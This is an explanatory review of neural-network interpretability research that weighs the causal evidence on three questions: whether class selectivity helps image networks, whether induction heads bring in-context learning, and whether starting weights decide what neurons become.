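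The same α doesn't necessarily make the penalty equally strong in both studies, though. Leavitt and Morcos calculated the penalty separately for each batch of pictures. A batch had 4,096 pictures from 200 classes for Tiny ImageNet and 256 pictures from 10 classes for CIFAR-10, an average of over 20 pictures per class in both cases. For ImageNet, Ranadive and colleagues used batches of 256 pictures from 1,000 classes. A typical batch contains about 226 of those classes, and nearly nine in ten of the classes it contains have only one picture.

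If they also calculated the penalty batch by batch, "the average activation on the favourite class" would usually have been the activation on a single picture. The penalty would then have discouraged units from responding much more strongly to one picture than to others, regardless of class. Class selectivity did fall when they measured it on 50,000 separate pictures, but the penalty may also have suppressed units' responses to many other useful differences between pictures. Leavitt and Morcos had called applying the method to large numbers of classes an open problem.

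A penalty of this strength is also large compared with the ordinary loss. A network guessing among 1,000 classes has a loss of ln 1000, or about 6.9. With α = −20, an average selectivity of 0.3 adds 6 to the loss. Early in training, reducing that penalty could easily take priority over learning to classify. After an epoch, the network already has useful features, and training may be able to preserve them while lowering selectivity.

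So any equally strong disturbance during the first epoch might have harmed the network. Ranadive and colleagues' results on smaller ResNets provide some support for this. In ResNet18 and ResNet34, only the last two modules showed an early rise in selectivity, so just one of the three penalised modules had a peak to suppress. The strong penalty still did more harm when applied from the start than when applied from epoch 5.

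To help decide the matter, researchers could apply a placebo penalty during the first epoch, equally strong but aimed at some other property of the activations. They could also use much larger batches, so that the original penalty really does target classes.

### Does the penalty change more than selectivity?

The same question arises for the smaller networks, where the penalty did target classes. In a follow-up, *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020), Leavitt and Morcos found that the penalty changed several other properties. With α = −2, ResNet18's accuracy on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted pictures rose from 13.5% to 17%, but the network became easier to fool with *adversarial* pictures, which an attacker alters slightly to cause a mistake. Activations in its early layers also varied along more independent directions.

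These could all be consequences of lower selectivity, or they could be separate effects of the penalty. Suppose the penalty makes a layer use more independent directions, and this raises accuracy. Accuracy would then go up as selectivity went down, even if selectivity had no effect on accuracy. Varying α can't separate the two explanations because it changes selectivity and the number of independent directions together.

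Leavitt and Morcos also tested whether robustness affects selectivity. Training on artificially altered pictures to improve robustness lowered selectivity, while training on adversarial pictures raised it. They conclude that selectivity and robustness each affect the other, but a confounder could produce the same pattern.

Changing selectivity by different methods would help isolate its effect, because the methods are unlikely to have the same side effects. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022) used another method in very small networks. It started the neurons with negative biases, which increased the number that responded to a single feature of the input. This usually didn't reduce performance significantly, although some of the networks did slightly worse. Leavitt and Morcos's reward for selectivity may therefore have lowered accuracy partly through side effects, but the tasks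 are too different to be sure.

This uncertainty matters less for the claim that networks can do without much selectivity, because a network that classifies well with little selectivity is proof of that, whatever else the penalty changed. It matters much more for the claims that selectivity reduces accuracy or that networks need it early in training, because both require that selectivity itself caused the difference in accuracy.

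The evidence therefore suggests that image networks have little need for class selectivity in their early and middle layers once training is under way. Selectivity probably does something useful in the first epoch, but without a placebo control this is less certain than the critical-period interpretation implies.

Nobody knows what that useful role would be. Ranadive and colleagues propose that early layers find crude shortcuts to the right class, which later layers pass on to the output. Early and late layers respond to pictures in similar ways during the first epochs, and the similarity fades at about the same time as the peak in selectivity. But this is only a correlation in time, and ResNets have connections that carry a layer's input past it, which could make their layers similar early on whether or not the network used such a shortcut.

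### Beyond image networks

Recent studies of other networks mostly use ablation. *What Do Neurons Listen To?* (2026) studied a general-purpose audio model. Removing neurons specific to certain classes, including 26 shared by classical music and jazz, affected classification more than removing random neurons did.

*Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) looks at words with several meanings, such as "bank". GPT-2 identified the right meaning 73% of the time. Removing neurons selective for one meaning lowered accuracy by 8 percentage points, while removing neurons that didn't distinguish between meanings lowered it by less than 1 point. The paper calls the selective neurons causally necessary, which is too strong if it means the model can't distinguish meanings without them, because accuracy was still about 65% after they were removed.

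In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), researchers removed neurons that respond to the *agent* of a sentence, the person or thing performing the action. Scores for identifying agents fell by 2.9% and 1.9% in the two smaller models but rose by 1.9% and 14.4% in the two larger ones. The researchers explain this difference by proposing that larger models develop redundant or interfering neurons.

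A few researchers have changed how language models are trained, focusing on *monosemantic* neurons, which respond to a single feature such as French text. *Learning from Emergence* (2023) reports that switching off a French neuron did more damage in a smaller model than in a larger one. From this, the researchers hypothesised that larger models perform better partly because they have fewer monosemantic neurons. Model size is an obvious confounder, since larger models also differ in other ways that could improve performance.

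Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, tested the idea by suppressing such neurons while pretraining language models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights, and report that this was beneficial. They decided what to suppress with the score

(z − average z)² / variance of z,

where z is the neuron's activation. An activation of 9 in a neuron with an average of 1 and a variance of 4 scores 64 / 4 = 16. Averaged over all inputs, this score is about 1 for every neuron, so it picks out unusual activations rather than monosemantic neurons. Known monosemantic neurons did score higher on their own feature than on other inputs. But the method also suppresses strong responses to other things, and Wang and colleagues track how often this happens.

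*Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion. It found no clear relationship between monosemanticity and model size. When training on people's preferences between answers included a penalty on correlations between features to encourage monosemanticity, performance improved on three datasets.

These two training experiments don't directly contradict each other. One suppressed unusual activations while models learned to predict text, and the other reduced correlations in models that already could. Either change could improve a model for reasons unrelated to how many of its neurons respond to a single feature.

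## Did the appearance of induction heads bring in-context learning?

Researchers have claimed that the sudden appearance of induction heads early in training gives language models *in-context learning*, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt without any change of weights. This claim is bolder than the one about class-selective neurons. Singh and colleagues used clamping experiments to study how induction heads form, which is a separate question from what their appearance causes. The earliest evidence that they bring in-context learning came largely from changes that occurred at the same time in training.

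### How the circuit works

For simplicity, suppose each word is one token and a text contains "Mrs Dursley", then later "Mrs" again. The induction circuit uses two heads to predict "Dursley". At the position of "Dursley", a *previous-token head* in an early layer records that the token before it was "Mrs". At the second "Mrs", the induction head in a later layer matches the current token with that record, attends to "Dursley" and raises its logit.

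The circuit works for any pair of tokens, including pairs that never occurred in training. It also makes predictable mistakes, since it raises the probability of "Dursley" even when the next word is "Potter". A standard model with only one layer can't contain the circuit, because it has no earlier head to record which token came before each one.

Researchers look for induction heads with random tokens that repeat, so that ordinary word patterns are no help. If s random tokens are followed by the same tokens without the last one, a head's *prefix-matching score* is

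score = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s)] / (s − 1),

where A(p, q) is the share of its attention that the head gives to position q when the model is at position p. Take "fish red seven moon fish red seven", where s is 4. An induction head should attend from the second "fish" to the first "red", from the second "red" to the first "seven", and from the second "seven" to "moon". If it gives them 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention, it scores 0.8.

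The score measures only where a head attends, so a head that finds "moon" and then *lowers* the logit for "moon" gets just as high a score. A true induction head must also copy the token it finds.

### The evidence from 2022

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large language models. They studied 34 models, from one-layer networks to a model with 13 billion weights, with one training run for each. Their measure, which later researchers call the *token-loss difference*, is

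L₅₀ − L₅₀₀,

where L₅₀ is the average loss on the 50th token of a text and L₅₀₀ the average loss on the 500th. (They subtracted the other way round, so their scores are negative.) The loss on a token is its surprisal, −log P. A model that makes good use of earlier text should do better at token 500 than at token 50. A difference of 0.4 means that the correct token is typically about 1.5 times as probable at the later position.

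In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, then stayed there. Induction heads appeared during the same period. One-layer models showed no such rise and developed no induction heads. On the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models mostly became better at predicting repeated phrases, but became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", which comes after two mentions of "Mrs Dursley".

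Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence by type and by size of model. "Small" here means one to six layers.

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| Induction heads and the rise in the score appear together | Correlational | Correlational |
| Changing the architecture moves both | Interventional | Interventional, but weak |
| Removing induction heads lowers the score | Causal | Not tested |
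| Some induction heads also translate or match patterns | – | Shows plausibility only |
| The circuit's known workings should help prediction | Mechanistic | Mechanistic, less certain |
| Large models resemble small ones in all these measurements | – | Analogy |

The striking co-occurrence of induction heads and in-context learning could have a common cause. Models may learn at this point in training to combine the work of different layers, which would make both induction heads and other useful circuits possible. Olsson and colleagues raise this possibility themselves.

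They tried to separate the two by making induction heads easier to form. A head decides where to attend by comparing the current token with a *key*, a vector that each earlier token supplies. In the modified models, each head blended a token's key with the key of the token before it:

new kⱼ = σ(α) × kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) × kⱼ₋₁,

where training chooses α and σ(α) lies between 0 and 1. A single head can now match "Mrs" and attend to "Dursley" without help from an earlier layer. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. This is better evidence than the co-occurrence, but the change gives every head information about the previous token, so it also makes any other calculation that needs that information easier.

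The ablations are the most direct test. In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all of the token-loss difference. The result was less clear in small models with MLPs, where a head can matter through its effect on later neurons. Removing most other heads in the attention-only models increased the difference. Olsson and colleagues suggest that this damaged ordinary prediction and left more tokens that in-context learning could help predict, so the difference can increase even when the model gets worse.

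For large models there were no ablations, only examples of what some induction heads do. One head in the largest model copied random tokens but also attended to the matching word when a sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the same category in lists with entries such as "June grape: 1". These heads can clearly do more than literal copying, but nobody tested whether the model could still translate or sort the lists without them.

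The choice of measure is a bigger problem than the missing ablations. After the jump, a two-layer model and the model with 13 billion weights had about the same token-loss difference. Large models are much better at learning a task from a few examples, usually called *few-shot* learning, so this difference can't be a measure of that ability. Olsson and colleagues distinguished the two meanings of in-context learning and chose the loss because it covers all kinds of text, but many readers took their results to be about few-shot learning.

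### Which heads matter for few-shot tasks?

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compare induction heads with *function-vector heads*, whose activations represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for instance, the task is to name the capital, and the answer is "Cairo". They average a head's activation over many such prompts. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, so that Greece is paired with Beijing, and replace the head's activation with the average. The head's function-vector score is how much this raises the probability of "Cairo".

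Yin and Steinhardt ablated induction heads and function-vector heads in twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion weights, and tested the models on 19 few-shot tasks. Removing function-vector heads hurt performance more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads also hurt performance more than removing random heads, but the two types overlap somewhat. In five of the models, 5% to 15% of the top induction heads were also top function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt left the top 2% of function-vector heads intact, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights hurt performance about as much as removing random heads.

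The token-loss difference gave nearly the opposite result. In models with more than 345 million weights, it depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads, though the gap shrank as the models grew. The same ablations can therefore suggest that either type of head is the source of "in-context learning", depending on the measure.

The comparison is somewhat uneven. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on few-shot tasks, but chose induction heads for where they attend on random tokens. Heads that affect one set of tasks are likely to affect similar ones, even when the selection and test tasks differ, as they did here. Other heads may also compensate for missing induction heads, as in the earlier cases of redundancy. Still, if induction heads were the main mechanism for few-shot learning in these models, removing up to a fifth of all heads, starting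 with those with the highest induction scores, should have done more damage than removing random heads.

Yin and Steinhardt also looked at eight training checkpoints from each of seven models. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that learning induction may help models learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

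This is again a correlation in time. Something about a head, such as its layer, may help it develop both behaviours without one leading to the other. Some function-vector heads also had low induction scores throughout, so at least those heads didn't start as induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt propose removing induction heads *during* training to see whether function-vector heads still develop.

### Training without a reward for copying

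That test is hard to run. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, first penalised the prefix-matching attention pattern. When they applied the penalty to random sequences, the models stopped showing the pattern there but kept it on natural text. When they applied it to natural text, the prefix-matching score fell everywhere, but the models learned to copy by reading from a neighbouring position instead. Aoyama and Wilcox's study of reading times used a similar penalty on random tokens, so these failures are a reason for caution about it. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues also tried resetting the weights of induction heads whenever they appeared, but the model ended up with about three times as many.

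Şahin and colleagues therefore removed the reward for copying. Their method, HAPAX, is named after *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. It ignores the model's error on a token if that token and the one before it have already occurred as a pair in the same context. In "the cat sat and the cat ran", it ignores the error on the second "cat", because "the cat" has occurred before. It counts the errors on the second "the" and on "ran", because "and the" and "cat ran" are new pairs.

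They trained two models with a billion weights each, one normally and one with HAPAX, from the same seed and on the same 41.7 billion tokens. In the HAPAX run, they ignored errors on 31.7% of the tokens. As a control, they trained a third model, ignoring errors on the same number of tokens in each context, chosen at random, for the first 5,000 of the 19,900 steps.

At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued a repeated random sequence correctly 93.7% of the time, the randomly masked model 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%. So the HAPAX model copied poorly because of which tokens HAPAX ignored, not how many. In the ordinary model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8, and their scores rose suddenly. Under HAPAX, only one head did, and its score rose gradually over 1,800 steps.

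The researchers then tested the finished models on 34 *abstractive* tasks, in which the model has to work out an answer, such as a country's capital, instead of finding it in the prompt. Each prompt had five examples. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples anyway. The last two columns show results from a second test that excluded the right answer from the examples.

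| Tasks | Ordinary | HAPAX | Ordinary, answer kept out | HAPAX, answer kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and capitals (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Judging whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

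Few-shot ability on these tasks therefore developed without the usual burst of induction heads. When the answer was kept out of the examples, it also developed at about the same time in both models. The ordinary model should have improved sooner if the burst had sped up its learning.

Function-vector heads also formed under HAPAX, and ablating them still reduced accuracy on abstractive tasks. This is the best evidence against the stepping-stone idea, at least the version in which many strong induction heads must form first.

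The results were very different on tasks that require picking something out of the prompt. When asked to choose the first of three items, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%. Among the tasks of this type that showed a significant difference, HAPAX did worse on all but one. So copying does matter for a large class of few-shot tasks.

### HAPAX also teaches models not to copy

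The apparent improvement in few-shot learning in the last column of the table may arise because HAPAX penalises literal copying. In the example sentence, an induction head at the second "cat" would predict "sat", but the next token is "ran", which counts towards the loss, so training penalises the copy. In general, a token counts only if it differs from every token that followed the same preceding token earlier in the context. Literal copying is therefore never right on the tokens that count and is often wrong, so training with HAPAX discourages it.

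The HAPAX model accordingly became worse at repeating natural text as training went on. Of its ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, six lowered the logit of the token they found, compared with two in the ordinary model. Some prefix matching may survive because finding the previous continuation helps the model rule it out. Another reason, according to Şahin and colleagues, is that models need previous-token heads for other purposes, and later heads can use them.

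The HAPAX model's tendency not to repeat affects its results on both few-shot tests. In a prompt such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", every answer follows a colon, and HAPAX has taught the model that the token after a colon is unlikely to be one that followed an earlier colon. This hurts the model when the right answer is among the examples and helps it when it isn't. On the task of judging whether a text is positive or negative, excluding the right answer means that all five examples have the wrong one. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 64.6% to 2.7%, while the HAPAX model's rose from 17.4% to 36.8%. These changes are little evidence of how well the models understand the text.

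The drop on whole passages under the standard test, from 39.2% to 9.4%, may be partly the same effect. This drop also accounts for the HAPAX model's small overall deficit, since the model averages 20.4% on the other 31 tasks, compared with 18.8% for the ordinary model.

The fairest comparison is on tasks where the right answer almost never appears among the examples. The HAPAX model turned present-tense verbs into the past correctly 78.2% of the time, compared with 55.3% for the ordinary model, and scored 42.3% against 29.6% on capital cities. The ordinary model may lose some of these points by wrongly repeating an answer from the examples, so the HAPAX model doesn't necessarily have a better grasp of grammar or geography. But it performs this well without the burst of induction heads, which counts against the claim that the burst is necessary for in-context learning.

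### How far the result goes

A stricter version of HAPAX also ignored pairs of tokens that resembled an earlier pair, such as the same word with and without a leading space. It ignored 52.5% of the tokens and reduced copying further. Accuracy on the abstractive tasks fell to 10.9% on the standard test and 12.8% with the answer kept out, below the ordinary model on both. This could mean that induction matters and that the milder version left enough of it in place. The drop could also have occurred because the stricter rule leaves the model much less to learn from, as Şahin and colleagues point out. Translation improved to 7.9%, which is hard to explain if copying is essential. Training another model with 52.5% of its tokens ignored at random would help separate the two explanations.

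The milder version didn't eliminate copying either. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy on random sequences was 66% below the ordinary model's, so it had recovered to perhaps a third of the normal level. The experiment shows that models can learn abstractive tasks with few and weak induction heads, but it doesn't show that they can learn them without any.

The main comparison uses one seed. Two further seeds, trained on different hardware and at a different numerical precision, gave the same general pattern, with one and two heads scoring above 0.8 under HAPAX, compared with eight and nine under normal training. A pair of models with 2.8 billion weights also showed this pattern, and in that pair the HAPAX model was slightly ahead even on the standard test (25.2% against 23.0%). All of these models are small by current standards and fail at most of the tasks. The random-masking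 control stopped at step 5,000, and the researchers report its copying and loss but not its few-shot accuracy.

The HAPAX results are clearer for the token-loss difference. In the two extra seeds, the ordinary models' difference rose to 0.45 and settled at about 0.42, while under HAPAX it stayed near zero and then became negative, because later parts of a text contain more repetition, which HAPAX models predict badly. When Şahin and colleagues calculated the difference only at tokens that exact copying couldn't predict, the ordinary model showed no sudden jump. The jump that Olsson and colleagues observed therefore seems to be the start of copying itself, and few-shot ability on abstractive tasks can develop while the token-loss difference falls.

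### Does adding induction help?

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, encouraging them should improve it. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with Bi-Induct, which mixes short artificial sequences into ordinary training text. In some runs, each sequence had 20 random tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again. In others, the second half was reversed, or the direction varied at random. At the start of training, one of these sequences accompanied about half of the natural texts, and the share fell steadily to zero by the end. All runs at a given model size used the same amount of computation.

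These are the average scores on 19 few-shot tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list:

| Training | 130 million weights | 500 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| With repeated sequences | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| With reversed sequences | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| With both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

There was almost no difference on 14 standard language tests, but most scores were close to chance, so these tests were unlikely to reveal one.

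Sabry and Belz conclude that Bi-Induct reliably increases induction activity without consistently improving few-shot performance. Their manipulation check supports the first claim only in the two smaller sizes, where the Bi-Induct models had induction heads in earlier layers and slightly more of them (five against three and eight against seven in the best runs). At a billion weights, the ordinary model had more induction heads, twelve against six, and its early peaks were higher. The largest gap in the table therefore comes from a comparison in which Bi-Induct failed to increase induction activity. If anything, the model with more induction activity did better there, which makes sense because ten of the 19 tasks involve picking an item from a list.

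The smaller models are a fairer test, and more induction activity brought them no consistent benefit. The increase was modest, though. The artificial sequences also replaced some natural text, which made every Bi-Induct model worse at predicting ordinary writing.

The researchers then removed the head with the highest induction score in each layer. The table gives the relative change in few-shot accuracy and, in brackets, the change after removing the same number of random heads.

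| Training | 130 million weights | 500 million weights | 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With repeated sequences | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
| With reversed sequences | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

Removing induction heads did the most damage in the ordinary models at every size. Sabry and Belz infer that ordinary training makes a model rely on a few essential heads, while Bi-Induct spreads the work over several that can replace one another. The random controls make this less certain. At 500 million weights, the damage specific to induction heads is 10.4 points in the ordinary model, 12.5 in the model trained on both kinds of sequence and 14.1 in the one trained on repeated sequences. At 130 million weights,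 removing random heads from the ordinary model improved its score by 17%, or less than one percentage point of accuracy, which shows how noisy such low scores are.

In all twelve comparisons, though, removing induction heads did more damage than removing random ones. Fully trained models of this size do use these heads for few-shot tasks, at least when many of the tasks involve selecting from a list. This result is compatible with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations, because Sabry and Belz didn't exclude induction heads that might also be function-vector heads from the ones they removed.

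### Which version of the claim survives

The best-supported claim is that induction heads produce the sudden improvement in predicting later tokens. In small models, removing the heads eliminates most of the token-loss difference, and removing the reward for copying during training prevents the sudden improvement in models with up to 2.8 billion weights. Models also need copying for few-shot tasks whose answers are in the prompt.

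The evidence contradicts the broader claim that the appearance of induction heads brings few-shot learning in general. Models without the burst learned to form past tenses and name capitals from examples, and did so no later than models with it. Induction heads may still contribute to this learning in an ordinary run, with HAPAX models reaching the same result in another way, but the similar timing makes a large contribution unlikely at these sizes. Nobody has run the experiment on much larger models or on tasks that require several steps of reasoning.

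## Do a neuron's starting weights decide what it becomes?

In one sense, a neuron's starting weights must decide what it becomes. The neurons in a layer train on the same examples under the same rule, so apart from noise such as dropout, only their starting weights can make one a dog detector and its neighbour a cat detector. If a researcher swapped two neurons' incoming and outgoing weights before training and repeated the run exactly, the two would exchange roles.

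To help predict which neuron will become a dog detector, a claim about starting weights must name a property, such as their size, that affects the outcome even when the data order or the rest of the network changes. In *controlled initialization*, a researcher tests such a claim by editing that property, training the edited network, and checking whether the outcome changes as predicted.

### Circles that compete

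In *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small networks to add two whole numbers *modulo p*, keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by p. They mostly used p = 59, so 40 + 30 gives 11. Each number has an *embedding*, a list of 128 weights that represents it inside the network. Training adjusts these lists and the weights of two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

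The trained networks arrange the numbers in circles. A circle of frequency k places the number n at the angle 2πkn/p, so adding two numbers becomes adding two angles. Numbers that differ by p have the same angle, so the sum is automatically reduced to its remainder mod p. For p = 59 there are 29 possible frequencies. A random embedding contains some of each, much as a random language model contains traces of sentiment, but usually only three to five remain after training.

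To measure how much of a frequency the embedding contains, Ding and colleagues calculate its *Fourier signal*:

signal of k = ‖F‖², where F = Σ Eₙ × e^(−2πikn/p).

Here Eₙ is the embedding of the number n, i is the square root of −1, and the sum runs over all p numbers. The formula picks out the part of the weights that rises and falls k times as n goes from 0 to p. Suppose 127 of the 128 weights are the same for every number and the last is cos(2πkn/59). Then the signal of frequency k is (59/2)², or about 870, and the signal of every other frequency is zero.

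### From a forecast to an edit

Ding and colleagues first took ten random embeddings and trained 50 networks from each, varying the starting weights of the later layers and the choice of training examples. A frequency's survival rate, the share of those runs in which it survived, correlated strongly with its starting signal (r = 0.85).

This correlation is already better evidence of causation than most correlations in trained networks, because the starting signals are assigned by chance and no earlier event can have influenced both the signal and survival. The signals also predict survival even though they typically vary by only about 9% around their average in a random embedding with 128 weights per number.

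The forecast is much less reliable for a single run, because averaging over 50 runs hides the effect of everything else that varied. Ding and colleagues say that frequencies with large starting signals don't always survive. They also trained a classifier to predict survival from each frequency's signal and its rate of change after a few steps. It was right 83.8% of the time. If four of 29 frequencies survive, always predicting "dead" would be right 86% of the time, so the 83.8% means little unless the test had equal numbers of surviving and dead frequencies.

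Next they edited the starting weights by enlarging or shrinking one frequency's part of the embedding and converting the result back into ordinary weights, then trained the network. The frequency nearly always survived if its signal was much larger than the others', and rarely survived if it was much smaller. The edit leaves the frequency's pattern in the embedding unchanged, so only its size can explain the change, which the correlation alone couldn't establish. The edit also makes the signal much larger or smaller than chance would, which shows how far the effect extends.

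Editing the frequency changed its size relative to all 28 of its competitors at once. Ding and colleagues therefore built embeddings in which one frequency had a signal of s, another had a signal of r × s, with r between 0 and 1, and the rest had signals near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, so having the largest signal was sufficient for survival in these embeddings. The weaker one survived more often as r increased.

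A frequency didn't need a strong starting signal to survive. Frequencies that started near zero sometimes grew during training, presumably because the weights in later layers push the embedding towards other frequencies too. So a researcher who inspected only the starting embedding could identify a likely survivor but couldn't rule out the other frequencies.

Another experiment shows that factors besides size also matter. Ding and colleagues trained a network normally and noted which frequencies ended with the strongest signals. They then went back to the starting embedding, set all but one or two frequencies to zero, and trained again.

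| Frequencies left in the starting embedding | What happened |
|---|---|
| The strongest from the normal run | The network revived others and ended with four |
| The two strongest from the normal run | It learned the task with those two, faster than normal |
| One chosen at random | It struggled and ended with at least three |
| Two chosen at random | It struggled and ended with at least three |

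Two random frequencies with no competitors did worse than the two strongest, so survival did not depend only on which frequencies had the largest starting signals. The two strongest may have done better because their signals were larger in absolute terms, or because they suited the starting weights of the later layers.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a precise version of the second explanation that applies to single neurons. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 neurons on addition modulo 23. After training, each neuron's incoming weights formed a wave across the 23 numbers, and its outgoing weights formed another wave of the same frequency. Each wave has a *phase*, which determines where its peaks fall. In the trained network, a neuron's outgoing phase is always twice its incoming phase.

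A random neuron starts with a mixture of all 11 possible frequencies, and the two phases of each rarely match in this way. He and colleagues prove that the frequencies compete within each neuron, and that the one with the best starting combination of large size and well-matched phases grows exponentially faster than the others and comes to dominate. The proof assumes very small starting weights and mostly uses a simpler activation function than the experiments. The networks also differ from those of Ding and colleagues. Still, the proof suggests why size alone predicts the outcome imperfectly, since a smaller frequency can overtake a large one whose phases are badly matched.

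### Same contribution, different future

Frequencies with different signals visibly differ at the start, but *Hidden Gauge Controls Feature Specialization in ReLU Networks* (Wang, 2026) shows that neurons can end up in different roles even if they start by responding to the same thing and contributing the same amount to the output.

A ReLU neuron outputs zero when its input total is negative and passes the total on unchanged when it is positive. On an input x, the neuron contributes a × max(0, w·x), where w is its list of incoming weights and a is its outgoing weight. Doubling a and halving w leaves this contribution unchanged on every input. Wang describes the neuron's size with two numbers:

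q = a‖w‖ and δ = a² − ‖w‖².

The direction of w determines what the neuron responds to, and q is the strength of its contribution. The imbalance δ measures how that strength is divided between the two sets of weights, and does not affect the starting output.

Take eight neurons whose incoming weights all point the same way, each with q = 1/8. An imbalance of 32 or −32 gives these values:

| | δ = +32 | δ = −32 |
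|---|---|---|
| Outgoing weight, a | 5.66 | 0.022 |
| Length of incoming weights, ‖w‖ | 0.022 | 5.66 |
| Strength, q | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| a / ‖w‖ | 256 | 1/256 |

The last row determines how fast training turns w in a new direction. A change in w alters the output in proportion to a, so training adjusts w more strongly when a is large. The same adjustment turns w through a wider angle when ‖w‖ is small. The turning speed is therefore proportional to a/‖w‖, and for the same error it differs between the two columns by a factor of 256², or about 65,000. The strength q changes equally fast in both columns, because its speed depends on a² + ‖w‖², which is the same in both.

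Wang gave these neurons a single feature to learn, in a different direction from the one they started with. When all eight neurons had δ = +32, they turned together and each ended with an eighth of the feature. When one had +32 and seven had −32, the fast neuron learned the whole feature, and the contributions of the other seven fell towards zero. The two networks made the same predictions before training and, in the limit, after it.

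The eventual winner starts with activations 256 times smaller than those of the other neurons, but its large outgoing weight compensates. A researcher who predicted the winner from activity would therefore have picked the wrong neurons.

The slow neurons never catch up because they learn from the same error as the fast one. As the fast neuron learns the feature, the error shrinks, so there is less to turn the others. They keep pointing in nearly their original direction, where any contribution they make worsens the predictions, so training removes it.

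Wang proves that this happens for any number of neurons, m, under these assumptions:

- The inputs follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve in every direction), and the target is one ReLU feature.
- The neurons start with the same direction, at most 60° from the target, and each has a strength of 1/m.
- One neuron has an imbalance of +D and the others have −D, where D is large enough for that number of neurons.
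- Training follows the exact gradient in very small steps.

The researcher can make any neuron the winner by giving it the positive imbalance. In simulations with finite samples, the chosen neuron won in all 20 runs at every sample size and number of neurons tested.

Wang also tried a harder case with two target features, ten-dimensional inputs and eight neurons that started in different directions. Two neurons had positive imbalances, which made them turn faster. When each started near a different target, they learned the intended features in all 20 runs. Moving the positive imbalances to another pair that started near different targets moved the features to that pair, again in all 20 runs. But when both fast-turning neurons started nearer the same target, they learned the intended features in only 15 to 17 of the 20 runs, depending on the size of the imbalance. What a neuron learns therefore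 depends on its starting direction as well as its turning speed.

These interventions are unusually clean because changing δ leaves everything the network computes at the start unchanged. They show that the scale of the starting weights can determine a neuron's role, but not that it usually does. Under one common scheme for drawing starting weights, the squared length of a neuron's incoming weights averages 2, and its squared outgoing weight in a layer of eight averages 0.25 for each output. A network like Wang's would then start with imbalances of about −1.75 on average, far from a mixture of +32 and −32. *Weight decay*, a common training rule that steadily shrinks all weights, also reduces the imbalance over time.

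### Starting neurons as copies

If differences between starting weights give neurons their roles, removing those differences should prevent the neurons from specialising. Blumenfeld, Gilboa and Soudry (2019), in *Is Feature Diversity Necessary in Neural Network Initialization?*, tested this with a network that reads handwritten digits. They drew incoming weights for K neurons and copied them until the hidden layer was full:

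weights of a neuron = (1 − λ) × copied weights + λ × fresh random weights.

With λ = 0, the copies are exact. Their outgoing weights still differ, so training adjusts the copies differently and they can drift apart, but they didn't drift far enough to make up for the lost variety. Test error rose as the number of distinct neurons fell, and some very wide layers of copies did worse than narrower ones. With λ = 0.01, the harm disappeared.

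So neurons need to start out different, but a difference of 1% was enough. Each copied neuron shared the rest of its weights with many others, and the network still learned as well as one with independent weights. That makes it less likely that each neuron needs a particular, well-chosen set of starting weights.

The same researchers also trained a deep image network in which every channel in a layer started identical and most weights were zero. It reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, matching a network with ordinary starting weights. When they turned off dropout and made the computer's arithmetic exactly repeatable, accuracy stayed at 10%, the level of guessing. With dropout still off but the usual arithmetic restored, tiny rounding differences between calculations were enough for the network to learn.

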